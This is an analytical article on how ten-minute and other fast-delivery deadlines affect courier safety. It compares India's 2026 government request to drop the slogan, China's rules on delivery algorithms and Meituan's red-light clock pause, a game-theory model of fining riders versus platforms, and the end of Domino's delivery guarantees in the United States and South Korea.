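In a January press note, Cyberabad Traffic Police (2025), who cover part of the Hyderabad area, said that delivery workers often broke traffic rules "to meet tight deadlines". The offences included riding the wrong way and drunk driving, although deadlines hardly explain the drunk driving. After meeting with the platforms, the police announced that riders who broke the rules would face fewer assignments, lower incentives and possibly dismissal. They also recommended monitoring speed by GPS. None of these measures gave riders more time, so riders who already risked losing income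 for being slow could now lose it for speeding too.

Official data for the Hyderabad area record 91 gig workers as victims of road accidents in the first nine months of 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Gig Workers Pay With Life For Quick Deliveries*. Of the area's three police districts, Cyberabad recorded eight deaths and 43 injuries, and Rachakonda four deaths and 33 injuries. That leaves only three cases for the third district, which includes the centre of Hyderabad. Such a low number suggests that police there seldom recorded victims' occupations. Unions also say the figures are far too low.

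The count covers all gig workers, including drivers for ride-hailing apps, so it can't give a crash rate for ten-minute deliveries. Individual cases are also hard to interpret. Syed Wajeed, a former delivery rider, was returning from a delivery and no longer had a deadline to meet when a drunk motorcyclist hit him, fracturing his foot. He told the newspaper that the company asked for the medical bills but paid nothing.

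According to Entrepreneur India's *India Urges Quick Comm Platforms to Drop 10-Minute Delivery Deadline*, a survey of 173 food-delivery riders in Tamil Nadu found that 32% had been in a road accident at work. The figure has no comparison group, and food orders usually have longer deadlines than grocery orders, so it shows that delivery riding is dangerous but not how much the ten-minute model adds to the danger.

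Insurance claims could be a better source, because riders have a reason to report their injuries. Goyal said that Zomato and Blinkit spent more than Rs 1 billion (about $11 million) on insurance for riders in 2025, with accident cover of up to Rs 1 million and up to Rs 50,000 for lost pay. That spending does not show how many riders were hurt or how many received money. Riders dispute how well the cover works, according to Inc42's *Insurance Promises Vs Ground Reality*. Santosh Pawar, a Blinkit rider in Mumbai who slipped on a waterlogged road and fractured a wrist, told DW that the platform offered no compensation or medical support and only messaged him to ask when he would be back online.

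To isolate the effect of the ten-minute model, researchers would need crash rates for each delivery time the app showed customers. They would also need riders' speeds while moving, especially on orders that were already late. Platforms could calculate much of this from their order records and location data from riders' phones.

### What Indian law gives riders

The Code on Social Security, which Parliament passed in 2020, was India's first national law on gig work. It treats gig workers as people outside a traditional employment relationship and provides for benefits such as accident insurance, health cover and old-age protection. Platforms are to contribute 1–2% of their annual turnover.

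Outlook Business' *Centre pre-publishes draft rules for four labour codes* describes draft rules under which a worker would qualify for the scheme after 90 days with one platform or 120 days across several. The government planned to bring the code fully into force on 1 April 2026. Riders who have just started would not qualify, and many riders are new. Sekharan and colleagues found new workers at the same warehouses on each visit.

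A levy on turnover pays for care after a crash but gives a platform little reason to prevent one, because two platforms with the same turnover would owe the same amount even if one had twice as many injured riders.

Rajasthan, Karnataka, Jharkhand and Bihar have gone further on how platforms treat workers by passing laws on gig work, and Telangana has drafted one. According to *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, they broadly fund social security, require platforms and workers to register, and place duties on platforms concerning complaints, termination and algorithms. The rules on algorithms could help a rider challenge an unfair penalty, but they do not limit how quickly a platform may expect an order to arrive.

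### The government's request in January 2026

Pressure on the government grew in late 2025. On 5 December Raghav Chadha, an opposition member of the upper house of Parliament, called for an end to ten-minute delivery, as The Week's *AAP's Raghav Chadha demands ban on 10-minute delivery services* (2025) reports. Riders went on strike on New Year's Eve. Their demands included an end to the ten-minute option, a return to pay of Rs 10 per kilometre and compensation for cancelled orders, according to Storyboard18's *With gig workers strike, 10-minute delivery rule scrapped*. A union federation said more than 200,000 workers took part. Goyal said Zomato and Blinkit delivered at a record pace that night.

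In early January, K Abhishek, a 25-year-old Zepto rider, lost control of his motorbike in Hyderabad and died under a bus. A union blamed the pressure of ten-minute delivery, according to NDTV, but nobody had established that he was hurrying.

On 13 January the labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, asked Blinkit, Zepto, Swiggy and Zomato to remove strict delivery times from their platforms and promotional material. The firms assured him that they would remove the times from advertisements and social media, according to Bizz Buzz's *Blinkit axes ultra-fast 10-min deliveries after govt nudge* (2026). Their assurance was narrower than his request, which also covered the platforms.

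Some newspapers called this a directive, but *10-Minute Delivery Gone, Work Stays the Same* (Srivastav, 2026) reports that the ministry had issued no written order ten days later. A firm that kept its old deadlines therefore broke no rule. Also on 13 January, Eternal (2026) told the National Stock Exchange of India that Blinkit had made "no change in business model" that could have a material impact on the company. The statement was for investors and does not directly address riders, but much slower deliveries would probably have had a material impact.

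The firms mostly changed their slogans. The Wire, an Indian news site, and The Week (2026) checked the apps around the time of the announcement, and Srivastav checked the firms' branding again on 23 January.

| App | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Blinkit | "Delivered in 10 minutes" became "delivered at your doorstep" | The app still offered 13-minute delivery hours after the news |
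| Zepto | "Delivered in 10 minutes" became "delivered in minutes" | Ten-minute wording on its LinkedIn page |
| Swiggy Instamart | It now called itself a "grocery delivery app" | The app showed estimates of 8 or 10 minutes on the day of the announcement |
| BigBasket | It moved away from slogans about speed | Ten-minute wording where it invited people to download the app |
| Flipkart Minutes | It began to change its branding | Ten-minute wording in its website's title |
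| Amazon Now | Nothing yet, as it was waiting for official guidance | "10-minutes" in the app's icon |

### What riders noticed afterwards

Some riders told NDTV they were relieved, and union leaders celebrated the decision as a victory. But riders who described their work reported little change. Two days after the announcement, one told Hussain and Khan that the app looked and worked the same, with the same penalties for rejecting orders and the same weekly bonus. Riders on several platforms told Srivastav that they had received no formal notice of a change, and that delivery times and incentives were as before. The Karnataka App-based Workers Union said that Blinkit's app still showed deliveries in under ten minutes.

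These accounts come from the first ten days, and a firm might need longer to change its dispatch software. Later reports suggest that the pressure continued. In April, DW found riders still on per-order pay and under intense pressure from incentives, with some working up to 18 hours a day. In August, a customer in Meerut allegedly assaulted a Blinkit rider who arrived a few minutes late (Ameesha S, 2026, *Such Goons Should Be Arrested*). One case is little evidence of how customers generally behave, but it suggests that some may still hold riders to a deadline the company no longer advertises.

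### Does removing the promise change the target?

Dropping the ten-minute slogan could help riders in two ways. Customers may complain less when an order takes fifteen minutes. A student interviewed by NDTV had seen friends become extremely rude to riders who arrived late. Firms can also lengthen their delivery times without breaking a public promise, and they have less reason to compete with rivals over a minute or two.

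Both effects depend on what the app shows customers. If a customer still sees "9 minutes" after placing an order, that estimate is the deadline, regardless of the slogan. Companies can also keep competing on these estimates, since customers can compare them across apps. At some firms, the slogan may never have matched the real target. Average delivery times ranged from 8 to 30 minutes across companies in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Race against time* (2026).

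Even if the estimates were also removed, per-delivery pay would still give riders a reason to hurry. At busy times, a Delhi rider who finishes each order in 18 minutes instead of 20 earns 11% more an hour and gets closer to the weekly bonus. In Media India Group's *Blinkit, Zepto drop 10-minute delivery promise after worker protests*, Mohammad Salman, a rider who had barely heard about the announcement, said nothing would really change until riders saw more money.

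The request therefore seems to have changed the advertising but left the target largely in place. Zomato also introduced safety training for riders, but this does not give them more time for each delivery. Changing the target would require changing the dispatch software or the pay formula.

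## China's rules on delivery algorithms

China's government has asked delivery platforms to change the software that sets riders' deadlines, whereas India's asked them to change their advertising. Since 2021, Chinese regulators have told platforms to relax their time limits, assume a slower riding speed and consult riders about the rules. Most of these measures are guidance or voluntary standards. Platforms have made changes in response that should take some pressure off riders, but no public figures show whether crashes have fallen as a result.

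### How platforms assign orders and set times

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published a six-month investigation of the two largest delivery platforms, Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me. The collective Chuang (2020) translated it into English. When a customer places an order, Meituan's software looks for a nearby rider with a direct route, and it usually gives each rider a batch of three to five orders. Five orders mean ten stops, which a rider could make in 10! / 2⁵ = 113,400 sequences, since each pickup has to come before its delivery. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that improvements to the system allowed four riders to do the work of five.

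Meituan sets each deadline at the longest of four estimates. The head of its delivery algorithm team said the software accounts for how fast riders can get up and down tall buildings. Riders described much longer waits than any estimate was likely to include. One said that a 74-storey tower in Chongqing had only one lift open to couriers, who waited 10 to 15 minutes to go up and another 15 to come down.

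Delivery systems could also underestimate distances. A blogger who worked briefly as a Meituan rider found that the app gave her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and calculated her time from the shortest route. Another rider said that the system counted a 7 km road trip as 5 km. A rider would have to go 40% faster to cover 7 km in the riding time meant for 5 km.

Part-time riders who arrived even a minute late lost half their fee for the order. Full-time riders worked from local stations, which usually kept late orders below 3%. A higher rate could reduce the income of everyone at the station, including the supervisor, and stations in the bottom 10% of their region risked being removed from the platform. One rider in Hunan carried more than ten orders at a time through a storm, slipping repeatedly on the roads. He earned less than usual that month because so many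 of the orders were late.

### How the deadlines shrank

Jin Zhuangzhuang, who managed a Meituan station for three years, told *Renwu* that the platform sent three "speed up" notices between 2016 and 2019. The longest time it allowed for a 3 km delivery fell from 60 minutes to 38. Across the industry, the average delivery time fell by ten minutes over the same period.

Thirty-eight minutes is generous for delivering a single order over 3 km, but the table shows why it can be tight for a batch. The table uses illustrative assumptions: a rider spends 14 minutes on waiting, parking and handover for one order, and each extra order adds five minutes of stops but no extra distance. The last row is the minimum that Shanghai's delivery industry adopted in 2023.

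| Time allowed for 3 km | Speed needed with one order | Speed needed for the last of three orders |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes (2016) | 4 km/h | 5 km/h |
| 45 minutes (2017) | 6 km/h | 9 km/h |
| 38 minutes (2018) | 8 km/h | 13 km/h |
| 30 minutes (Shanghai minimum) | 11 km/h | 30 km/h |

A minimum time for each order protects riders only if the platform also limits how many orders they carry or adds time for each extra order. Meituan's software stopped assigning orders to a rider who already had 12, but station supervisors could assign more by hand. One rider in a small city reported carrying 16 at busy times.

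The "speed up" notices suggest that Meituan chose at least some of these cuts and that they were not all automatic. Riders' shortcuts could still have shortened later time estimates. One rider in Shanghai told *Renwu* that he rode against traffic on almost every order, saving about five minutes each time.

### What the crash counts showed

*Renwu* used riders' accounts and police figures to link the shorter deadlines to crashes. The most detailed figures come from Shanghai and cover parcel and food couriers together. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) gives the total for 2017, and TechNode (2019) gives figures for the first half of 2019.

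| Shanghai couriers | 2017 | First half of 2019 | 2019 at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 117 | 325 | 650 |
| Injuries | 134 | 324 | 648 |
| Deaths | 9 | 5 | 10 |

Crashes rose more than fivefold, but deaths hardly changed. If deaths had risen as fast as crashes, there would have been about 25 in the first half of 2019 instead of five. Police rarely miss a death, so a likely explanation is that they began to record many more minor crashes, perhaps because couriers had become a public concern. Deliveries also increased, but neither source gives the number. The figures show that courier work injured hundreds of people a year in one city, but they are poor evidence that each delivery became more dangerous.

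Police in Chengdu reported 196 accidents and 155 casualties involving delivery riders in 2018, again without giving the number of orders. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had studied riders since 2017, told *Renwu* that shrinking deadlines must be the most important cause of the accidents. She based this on contact with nearly a hundred riders, which is good evidence of the pressure they felt but doesn't show what share of the accidents it caused.

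The article spread quickly, and Meituan apologised the next day. Caixin reported that the company promised riders eight more minutes per delivery, with longer times and lighter penalties in dangerous weather. Eight minutes is slightly more than the 2018 cut for a 3 km trip. Ele.me instead let customers offer to wait another five or ten minutes, and critics accused it of passing its responsibility to customers.

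### The rules from 2021 to 2026

Chinese regulators then issued a series of measures, but none made a minimum delivery time legally binding. In May 2026 the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation (2026) told a city legislator that no national or local law set specific requirements for delivery times.

| Date | Measure | What it asks of platforms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Guidance from seven national bodies | Stop assessing riders by the strictest algorithm and relax time limits | Guidance |
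| 2023 | Shanghai industry code | Allow at least 30 minutes for up to 3 km, and at least 45 minutes for 3 to 5 km | Self-regulation under official direction |
| From late 2024 | Campaign led by the cyberspace regulator | Correct problems in their algorithms | Official pressure, with no fixed delivery time |
| December 2025 | National standard on food delivery | Assume riders average no more than 15 km/h | Voluntary |
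| April 2026 | Government guidelines on platform work | Explain algorithms and hear workers' representatives | Guidance |

Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation* translates the 2021 guidance. The guidance told platforms not to use the "most stringent algorithm" to assess riders, and to choose a middle value for measures such as the number of orders. For example, if five riders take 22, 26, 30, 34 and 38 minutes for similar trips, the strictest target would be 22 minutes and the middle one 30. The middle target protects slower riders from having to match the fastest, but it also falls if all five start to hurry.

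The guidance also asked platforms to consider safety when giving a rider several orders, to consult riders and unions before changing assessments, and to pay at least the local minimum wage for normal work. After a rider had made deliveries continuously for four hours, the platform was to send a fatigue warning and assign no new orders for 20 minutes.

Investors took the document seriously even though it was only guidance. Meituan lost about $60 billion in market value over two days, although a wider crackdown on technology companies was also under way. In November 2021, more than a dozen riders told AFP reporters that little had changed (Seow and Zhang, 2021). One of them, Zhuang, said he now had 30 minutes for trips of up to 2 km, down from 40 to 50, according to *Battle the algorithms* (2021), the same report as carried by The Jakarta Post. The sample is too small to represent millions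 of riders, but it provides some of the only evidence on the guidance that did not come from the government or a platform.

The rule on breaks gives a clearer test because it contains numbers. In its May 2026 letter, the Shanghai regulator described how the platforms handled long hours.

| | After four hours | Later limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 guidance | Warning and 20 minutes without orders | None mentioned |
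| Taobao Flash Sale, Alibaba's delivery service | Reminder to rest | 20 minutes offline after 11 continuous hours |
| Meituan | No warning until eight hours | Forced offline after 12 hours in total |

Nearly five years later, neither platform was following the guidance in Shanghai. Twelve hours is also a loose limit. In a 2020 survey by a Beijing legal-aid centre, cited by Caixin, 28% of delivery workers worked 12-hour days.

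Shanghai's 2023 industry code comes closest to a pace limit. An e-commerce association wrote it under the direction of the city's commerce department and traffic police. According to the regulator, by May 2026 the main platforms had adopted 30 minutes as the minimum time against which they assess riders on short trips, so any tightening of those targets stops there. A legislator had asked for a citywide standard on minimum times, but the regulator replied that law-making takes a long time and that industry agreements were more practical. It added that platforms may advertise very fast delivery as long as they can consistently achieve it.

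The campaign that began in late 2024 addressed the data used to estimate delivery times. In an earlier letter, the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation (2025) acknowledged public concern that traffic violations were continually shortening these estimates. It reported that platforms had removed orders with implausibly short times, and orders involving violations, from the data their algorithms learn from. This could weaken the effect of violations on the estimates if platforms can identify them, which is harder when a rider runs a red light but finishes in a normal time.

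The December 2025 standard made the assumed riding speed explicit. Cheng (2025) reported in *New rules for food delivery sector*, in the state-owned China Daily, that some platforms had used the 25 km/h upper limit for electric bikes. At that speed 3 km takes 7.2 minutes, and at 15 km/h it takes 12. If the kitchen is five minutes late, a rider would need to average about 26 km/h to meet the 12-minute allowance but more than 80 km/h to meet the 7.2-minute one.

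Platforms are also supposed to account for weather, road conditions, buildings without lifts and the number of orders a rider is carrying. Meituan, JD and Taobao said they would apply the standard voluntarily. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic requirements for service management of food delivery platform* (2025) lists companies belonging to all three among its drafters. Their involvement probably made adoption easier and may also have kept out requirements they opposed.

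The guidelines of April 2026 concern how platforms make their rules, as do the European disclosure rules discussed later. *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, describes a right for workers to be informed about algorithm-related rules, to take part in making them and to have some choice over them. Platforms should hear from unions and worker representatives when changing order allocation, pay or delivery-time estimates, but this does not give riders a veto. A researcher at Meituan's institute told Xinhua that the company had explained its algorithms publicly 11 times, which shows more openness but not whether riders got any deadline changed.

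### What the platforms changed

Platforms have begun to show customers an estimated arrival window instead of a single time, according to the cyberspace regulator. An order due at 12:30 might now appear as due between 12:25 and 12:35. This gives the rider more time only if platforms count lateness from the end of the window. It may also make customers less likely to complain about a delay of a few minutes.

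Customers can still watch the courier on a map. *When Data Becomes Judgment* draws on interviews with 17 couriers and 23 customers in China. The app did not show customers that a kitchen was slow or that the courier had a second order, so they tended to see a stationary dot as laziness and a lengthening estimate as a broken promise. Some couriers chose routes that would look sensible on the customer's screen over more efficient ones, which loses them time they may have to make up elsewhere. The study did not measure speeds or crashes, but it suggests that a wider delivery window does not remove the pressure created by customers watching the map.

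Platforms have also reduced or removed penalties for lateness. The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation (2026) explained in a separate letter that platforms there have replaced simple fines with scores. Meituan scores riders on activity, service, contribution and safety. Riders with low safety scores may receive fewer orders or have to attend training, while those with high safety scores get priority. Taobao Flash Sale uses similar scores to place riders in nine ranks, from bronze to "king".

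A low score can hurt a rider more than a fine because it affects every later order. The safety score should at least discourage dangerous riding, since traffic violations lower it. But accidents lower it too, which gives riders a reason to hide minor crashes. If they do, the platform's accident figures will improve even if the roads are no safer.

Exemptions now cover some delays that riders cannot prevent. Meituan waives lateness penalties for extreme weather and abnormal road conditions. Sixth Tone reported that platforms are also to extend the deadline when one rider hands an order to another, and that a slow restaurant will no longer affect a rider's service score. These exemptions would have helped the rider in the Hunan storm. However, they depend on the platform recognising the delay, and local problems such as a blocked stairwell are harder to verify than extreme weather.

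Tianjin has reduced delivery delays with a digital access system that lets riders take their scooters into residential compounds where they previously had to leave them at the gate. A JD rider told Xinhua that walking in, delivering and walking out used to take at least 20 minutes. With gate access, riders can travel more slowly and still meet the same deadline.

### The red-light clock stop

Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale began pausing delivery timers at red lights in parts of Suzhou on 31 July 2026. Meituan extended the pilot to parts of Beijing on 13 August and to Wuxi on 17 August, and Taobao started in Qingdao the same day. JD has promised trials in Beijing. Meituan said it was considering more than 20 other cities and expected to cover over a million riders by the end of the year.

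Meituan's system combines live signal data from traffic authorities with the rider's location, direction and route. When the rider stops at a red light, the app shows the seconds left until green and a message that it is recording the wait. After the delivery, it shows the total waiting time and the new deadline.

Meituan's new system can greatly reduce the incentive to run red lights even if it gives riders no more time on average. Suppose the old estimate included an average of three minutes for red lights. A rider who ran every light could use those three minutes elsewhere. If the new system adds only the minutes a rider actually spends waiting, running a light no longer helps the rider meet the deadline.

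Riders paid per delivery still have a reason to save time. Saving three minutes on a 25-minute delivery by running red lights would let a rider complete almost 14% more orders an hour at busy times. The extension also has to apply to every order the rider is carrying, or waiting at a red light would still use up the time left for the other orders.

Xinhua and Sixth Tone, both state-owned, quoted Li Yipeng, a rider in Suzhou, as saying that he no longer needed to run red lights. One rider's account is weak evidence of the effect on others, and neither outlet reported how many riders ran red lights before or after the change.

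### Insurance attached to each order

China's usual work-injury insurance requires an employment relationship, which most platform riders lack. A newer scheme covers workers injured while carrying out an order, whichever platform it came from. Platforms pay a fee for each order and riders pay nothing. The scheme began as a pilot in 2022 and went nationwide on 1 July 2026, with 25 participating companies. By the end of that month, 34.59 million people were enrolled, according to Xinhua. That is more than three times the number of delivery riders, because the scheme also covers other platform work such as ride-hailing.

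Cai Daizhu, a 24-year-old rider in Ningxia, injured a knee ligament in a traffic accident less than a month after starting work and took nearly half a year to recover. He was entitled to about 28,000 yuan (about $4,140), and the scheme could reimburse further treatment. Under India's draft rules, a rider injured so soon after starting would not have qualified. A Chinese rider hurt between orders may have no cover, because the scheme requires the injury to happen during an order.

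If the fee does not depend on a company's injury record, it gives platforms as little reason to prevent injuries as India's levy on turnover does. The scheme could be more useful as a source of evidence, because its administrators need to know how many orders each platform delivers and how many injuries they compensate. Dividing the injuries by the orders would give an injury rate per order, which the police counts do not provide. Xinhua reported enrolment in the scheme but not the number of claims.

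### Should governments fine riders or platforms?

Chinese cities have mostly punished riders for dangerous riding. In July 2025 Shanghai introduced a colour-coded safety code that records each rider's traffic violations (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai initiates courier safety code to rein in traffic violations*, 2025). New riders need a green code, and riders with a red code may be suspended or blacklisted. In May 2026 city officials were still discussing how to enforce platforms' duties under Shanghai's rules on bicycles and electric bikes.

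A three-stage game model in *Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is the wrong way round.

1. The government sets a penalty A for riders and a penalty R for the platform when a delivery leads to an incident.
2. The platform sets the customer's delivery fee and the rider's pay.
3. The rider accepts or refuses the order and chooses how long to take.

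The customer orders only if the meal is worth more than the fee and the wait combined. If v is the value of the meal, x the distance, b the rider's pay per kilometre, αb the customer's fee per kilometre (with α above 1) and c the cost of each minute of waiting, the longest acceptable delivery time is

T = (v − αbx) / c

A higher fee therefore makes the customer less willing to wait. The chance of an incident is zero if the rider keeps to a safe speed s, and rises in a straight line as the delivery time t gets shorter:

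chance of an incident = 1 − st / x

If the government raises the penalty on riders, some will refuse orders unless the platform pays them more. Higher pay raises the customer's fee, and the customer then demands a faster delivery to make the order worthwhile. The rider has to go faster, so the higher penalty increases the chance of an incident.

A penalty on the platform works differently. Each incident now costs the platform money, so it prefers a longer delivery time and lowers the fee to keep the customer. Where the rider's minimum earnings don't constrain it, and the safe time is longer still, the platform's best choice is

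T = [m + R + (1 − 1/α)v] / [2c(1 − 1/α)]

where m is what the platform earns from the order apart from the delivery fee. A larger R makes T longer. In other cases R has no effect on the delivery time, but it never makes it shorter. Zhang, Tang and colleagues conclude that the best policy is generally to fine only the platform, and not so heavily that it stops serving distant customers. An earlier version of the model, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Delivery*, in which the platform also set a penalty for lateness, reached the same conclusion.

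The result depends on an assumption about why riders speed. In the model, a rider who has an incident loses the pay for that order. Expected pay per minute, before any fine, is the chance of a safe delivery multiplied by the pay and divided by the time:

(st / x) × (bx / t) = sb

The delivery time t cancels out. Going faster brings in more orders, but the losses from extra incidents exactly offset the gain, so a rider never has a reason to go faster than the customer requires. This removes the incentive to speed that per-delivery pay gave riders in the earlier examples. The researchers defend this choice with riders' accounts from several countries, and believe platforms' deadlines and penalties matter more than riders' wish to earn more.

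In their online appendix, Zhang, Tang and colleagues check their results by replacing the straight-line relationship between speed and risk with a curve. When risk on that curve rises only slowly with speed, riders choose to speed for the money, and the best policy includes fining them. Some US drivers on Reddit slowed down for fear of a ticket, which suggests that penalties on individuals can work at least in part. These findings weaken the case for not fining riders at all, but they still support fining platforms, since those fines lengthen deadlines under either assumption.

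The researchers set the model's values with data from a Chinese delivery platform, but they did not test the model against a city that had fined a platform. In one version, a rising penalty on the platform reduced the share of deliveries carrying any risk from 90% to slightly above 80%. Most deliveries still involved some speeding, because the policy that maximises the combined benefit to customers, riders, the platform and the public allows some incidents in return for more deliveries.

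### Did crashes fall?

Nobody has published crash or violation rates for the period after these changes. Zhang, Tang and colleagues write that tougher penalties on riders have not reduced incidents, but they had already reached that view in 2022, before most of the algorithm changes. Xinhua's account of the reforms and the Shanghai regulator's letters contain no accident figures. According to the regulator's 2025 letter, traffic police compile data on couriers' violations and accidents and send warnings to the platforms, so the city has much of the data needed for a before-and-after comparison.

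The red-light pilots offer the best chance of a proper test because they began on different dates in different places. Researchers could compare violations at junctions in Suzhou with those in similar cities that started later, before and after 31 July. They would have to account for monitoring, because a system that detects a rider waiting at a red light can probably also detect one riding through it, and riders might stop because the platform can see them rather than because they have extra time. Riders might also go faster between junctions to keep up their hourly earnings, so the study would need to measure crashes per delivery as well as red-light violations.

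## Bans on delivery-time guarantees and speed bonuses: the United States, Brazil and South Korea

Domino's Pizza dropped its 30-minute delivery guarantee in the United States in 1993 because of lawsuits over crashes. In 2011 Brazil banned bonuses based on the number of deliveries and promises of free goods for late orders. South Korea later barred time limits tight enough to cause accidents. No published crash rates show whether any of these measures made drivers or riders safer. Domino's deliveries became slower, but deliveries in India do not seem to have slowed after the ten-minute promise there was withdrawn.

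### How Domino's guarantee worked

From 1984, Domino's promised to deliver a pizza within 30 minutes of a phone order. Late pizzas were free until 1986, and after that the customer got $3 off, according to *Domino's Ends Fast-Pizza Pledge After Big Award to Crash Victim* (Janofsky, 1993). The company said that it never charged drivers for lateness and that punctual delivery depended mainly on a fast kitchen. A spokesman said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Domino's Fatalities Raise Safety Issue in Fast-Food Industry* that a pizza ideally left the store after 8.5 minutes, which gave the driver 21.5 minutes to travel one or two miles.

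A slow kitchen left the driver much less time. The table covers a trip of two miles (3.2 km) and assumes three minutes for red lights, parking and reaching the door.

| Pizza leaves the store after | Time left | Average speed needed while moving |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 minutes | 21.5 minutes | 10 km/h |
| 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 27 km/h |
| 23 minutes | 7 minutes | 48 km/h |
| 25 minutes | 5 minutes | 96 km/h |

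If a pizza had not left the store within 25 minutes, the store automatically marked it late and gave the discount however fast the driver went. This removed the reason to hurry with those orders, but not with orders that left after 23 or 24 minutes. A 20-minute cut-off would have kept the required speed in this example to 27 km/h.

In October 1985, a teenage Domino's driver near Pittsburgh pulled out of the car park 23 minutes after the customer had ordered, failed to yield and hit a couple's car. A manager allegedly took the pizza from the driver's car and handed it to another worker, saying there was still time, according to The Hustle's *The failure of the Domino's 30-minute delivery guarantee*.

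Drivers had reasons to hurry even without a fine. Domino's sent mystery customers to time deliveries, and its founder, Thomas Monaghan, said the results affected employees' pay, bonuses and promotions. One store near Indianapolis made the driver with the most late deliveries each week wear a "King of Lates" badge. In a 1984 company survey, 17% of drivers said they felt stressed by trying to arrive within 30 minutes, and 10% admitted to driving recklessly. But one driver in California said that only about 5% of his customers had ever mentioned the guarantee, and that the company's policy of firing drivers for a single traffic violation kept things from getting too hectic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury Award Ends Domino's 30-Minute Delivery Pledge*.

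### The deaths

According to The Hustle, Domino's acknowledged 20 deaths during 1988 in crashes that involved one of its drivers. In 1989, the company told The Christian Science Monitor that the true number was lower but declined to give a figure, on its lawyers' advice.

Joseph Kinney, who ran the National Safe Workplace Institute, estimated that Domino's drivers died at twice the rate of agricultural workers, who had 49 deaths per 100,000. He counted the part-time drivers as the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers. Twenty deaths would then give a rate of 100 per 100,000, but the 20 may include pedestrians and people in other cars. The institute later put the drivers' death rate at about the same as miners', or roughly 35 per 100,000, which would mean about seven driver deaths in a workforce of the same size.

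Neither estimate isolates the effect of the guarantee, because many of the drivers were teenagers, who have more crashes in any job. Federal Express also promised delivery by a set time, and it reported only two deaths in several years among about 20,000 full-time drivers. However, a ten-minute delay is far less likely to make an overnight delivery late than a 30-minute one.

Official records of individual crashes did not settle the question either. According to The Hustle, 17-year-old Jesse Colson was speeding to deliver a pizza outside Indianapolis in June 1989 when he hit a utility pole and died. OSHA's *Employee dies in motor vehicle accident on rainy night*, a federal record that appears to describe the same crash, mentions the rain but not his speed or how much time he had left to make the delivery.

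Kenneth Behrend, the lawyer for the Pittsburgh couple, learned from company documents that the most common crash was a minor one in which a driver overshot the customer's house, reversed and hit the car behind. Hurrying can cause such a crash even at low speed.

### How lawsuits ended the guarantee

Franchisees owned about two-thirds of Domino's stores, so the company could argue that a crash was the responsibility of the driver or the local owner. Behrend responded by suing over "negligent corporate policy", linking the crash to the 30-minute guarantee, and he showed other lawyers how to do the same. By 1990 he estimated that people had filed at least 200 lawsuits. Domino's won some of them. In May 1993 it agreed to pay $2.8 million to the family of Susan Wauchop, who died when a Domino's truck, allegedly speeding to meet the deadline, hit her van.

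That December, a St. Louis jury awarded Jean Kinder $750,000 in actual damages and $78 million in punitive damages for head and spinal injuries from a 1989 crash. News reports said the Domino's driver had run a red light, but each driver testified that the other had, according to Deseret News' *Domino's OKs Settlement with Woman*. Kinder later settled for what Domino's called "far less".

Domino's dropped the guarantee four days after the verdict. Monaghan said the award had "put us over the edge", but he maintained that the facts did not support the perception that the guarantee was dangerous. In Deseret News' *Domino's Puts the Brakes on 30-Minute Deliveries* (1993), he called driving speed "a very insignificant part" of punctual delivery. The time budget above supports this claim for pizzas that left the store promptly but not for those that left late.

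The lawsuits made Domino's pay more of the cost of injuries, and the jury's award was 105 times Kinder's actual damages. Such large awards can make up for the many injuries that never reach a court, but they also make the cost hard to predict. Fox Business' *Pizza-related claims ruined 30-minute delivery* describes similar pressure from insurers. According to Behrend, the litigation also led insurers to stop covering business driving under basic personal car policies. If so, some of the cost of later crashes shifted to the drivers.

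### What happened to speed and safety after 1993

A franchise in Spokane, Washington, had already made a smaller change: it stopped giving refunds for late deliveries to save money, but still promised delivery in 30 minutes. Four consumer groups considered this safer, but their spokesman had no accident statistics, according to The Ann Arbor News' *30-Minute Guarantee Under Fire*. Comparing crashes in Spokane with those at other franchises, before and after the change, could have shown whether the refund itself made drivers hurry. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, or one for the whole company after 1993.

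Fourteen years later, Cayman Compass' *Will twist on old vow deliver for Domino's Pizza?* reported that deliveries had slowed without the guarantee to motivate workers. This fits Zhang, Tang and colleagues' model, which predicts that penalties on a platform lead to longer delivery times. But the report doesn't give the size of the change, and slower kitchens may account for part of the slowdown.

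The threat of lawsuits lasted much longer than the news coverage. In 2007, Domino's new advertising agency considered reviving the guarantee but decided there was no legally safe way to do it. It settled on the slogan "You Got 30 Minutes", without a guarantee. Domino's tried to speed up only the kitchen work and told drivers to stay below the speed limit.

Fast delivery has since returned without the refund. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon's promise of 30-minute delivery collides with memories of Domino's drivers crashing*, reports that Amazon now sells 30-minute delivery in several US cities, carried out by gig workers. The company makes no time guarantee and says that it does not rush anyone. It will keep customers updated on their orders, which can also put pressure on workers, as couriers in China found with the customer's map.

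The researcher Katie Wells told The Hustle that bonuses, ratings and the need to keep food warm now make app drivers hurry. A lawyer may find it harder to link a crash to this mix of incentives than to a pizza chain's advertised delivery-time guarantee.

### The end of the guarantee in South Korea

Domino's had offered a similar guarantee in South Korea for about 20 years. Customers got 2,000 won (about $2) off each pizza if delivery took more than 30 minutes, and a free pizza or side dish if it took more than 45, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2011). Some customers held the lift or ignored the doorbell to get the free food. Pizza Marketplace's *Domino's Korea scraps 30-minute delivery guarantee* (2011) reports that riders who missed the deadline could lose pay.

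Unions protested outside Domino's headquarters in Seoul on 8 February 2011, after a 24-year-old part-time rider had died in December 2010. Global Voices linked his death to Domino's, but Pizza Marketplace described a December accident involving a Pizza Hut driver. Later in February, Domino's Korea ended its delivery-time guarantee, saying that it had always put safety first but was responding to growing concern about the risk to drivers.

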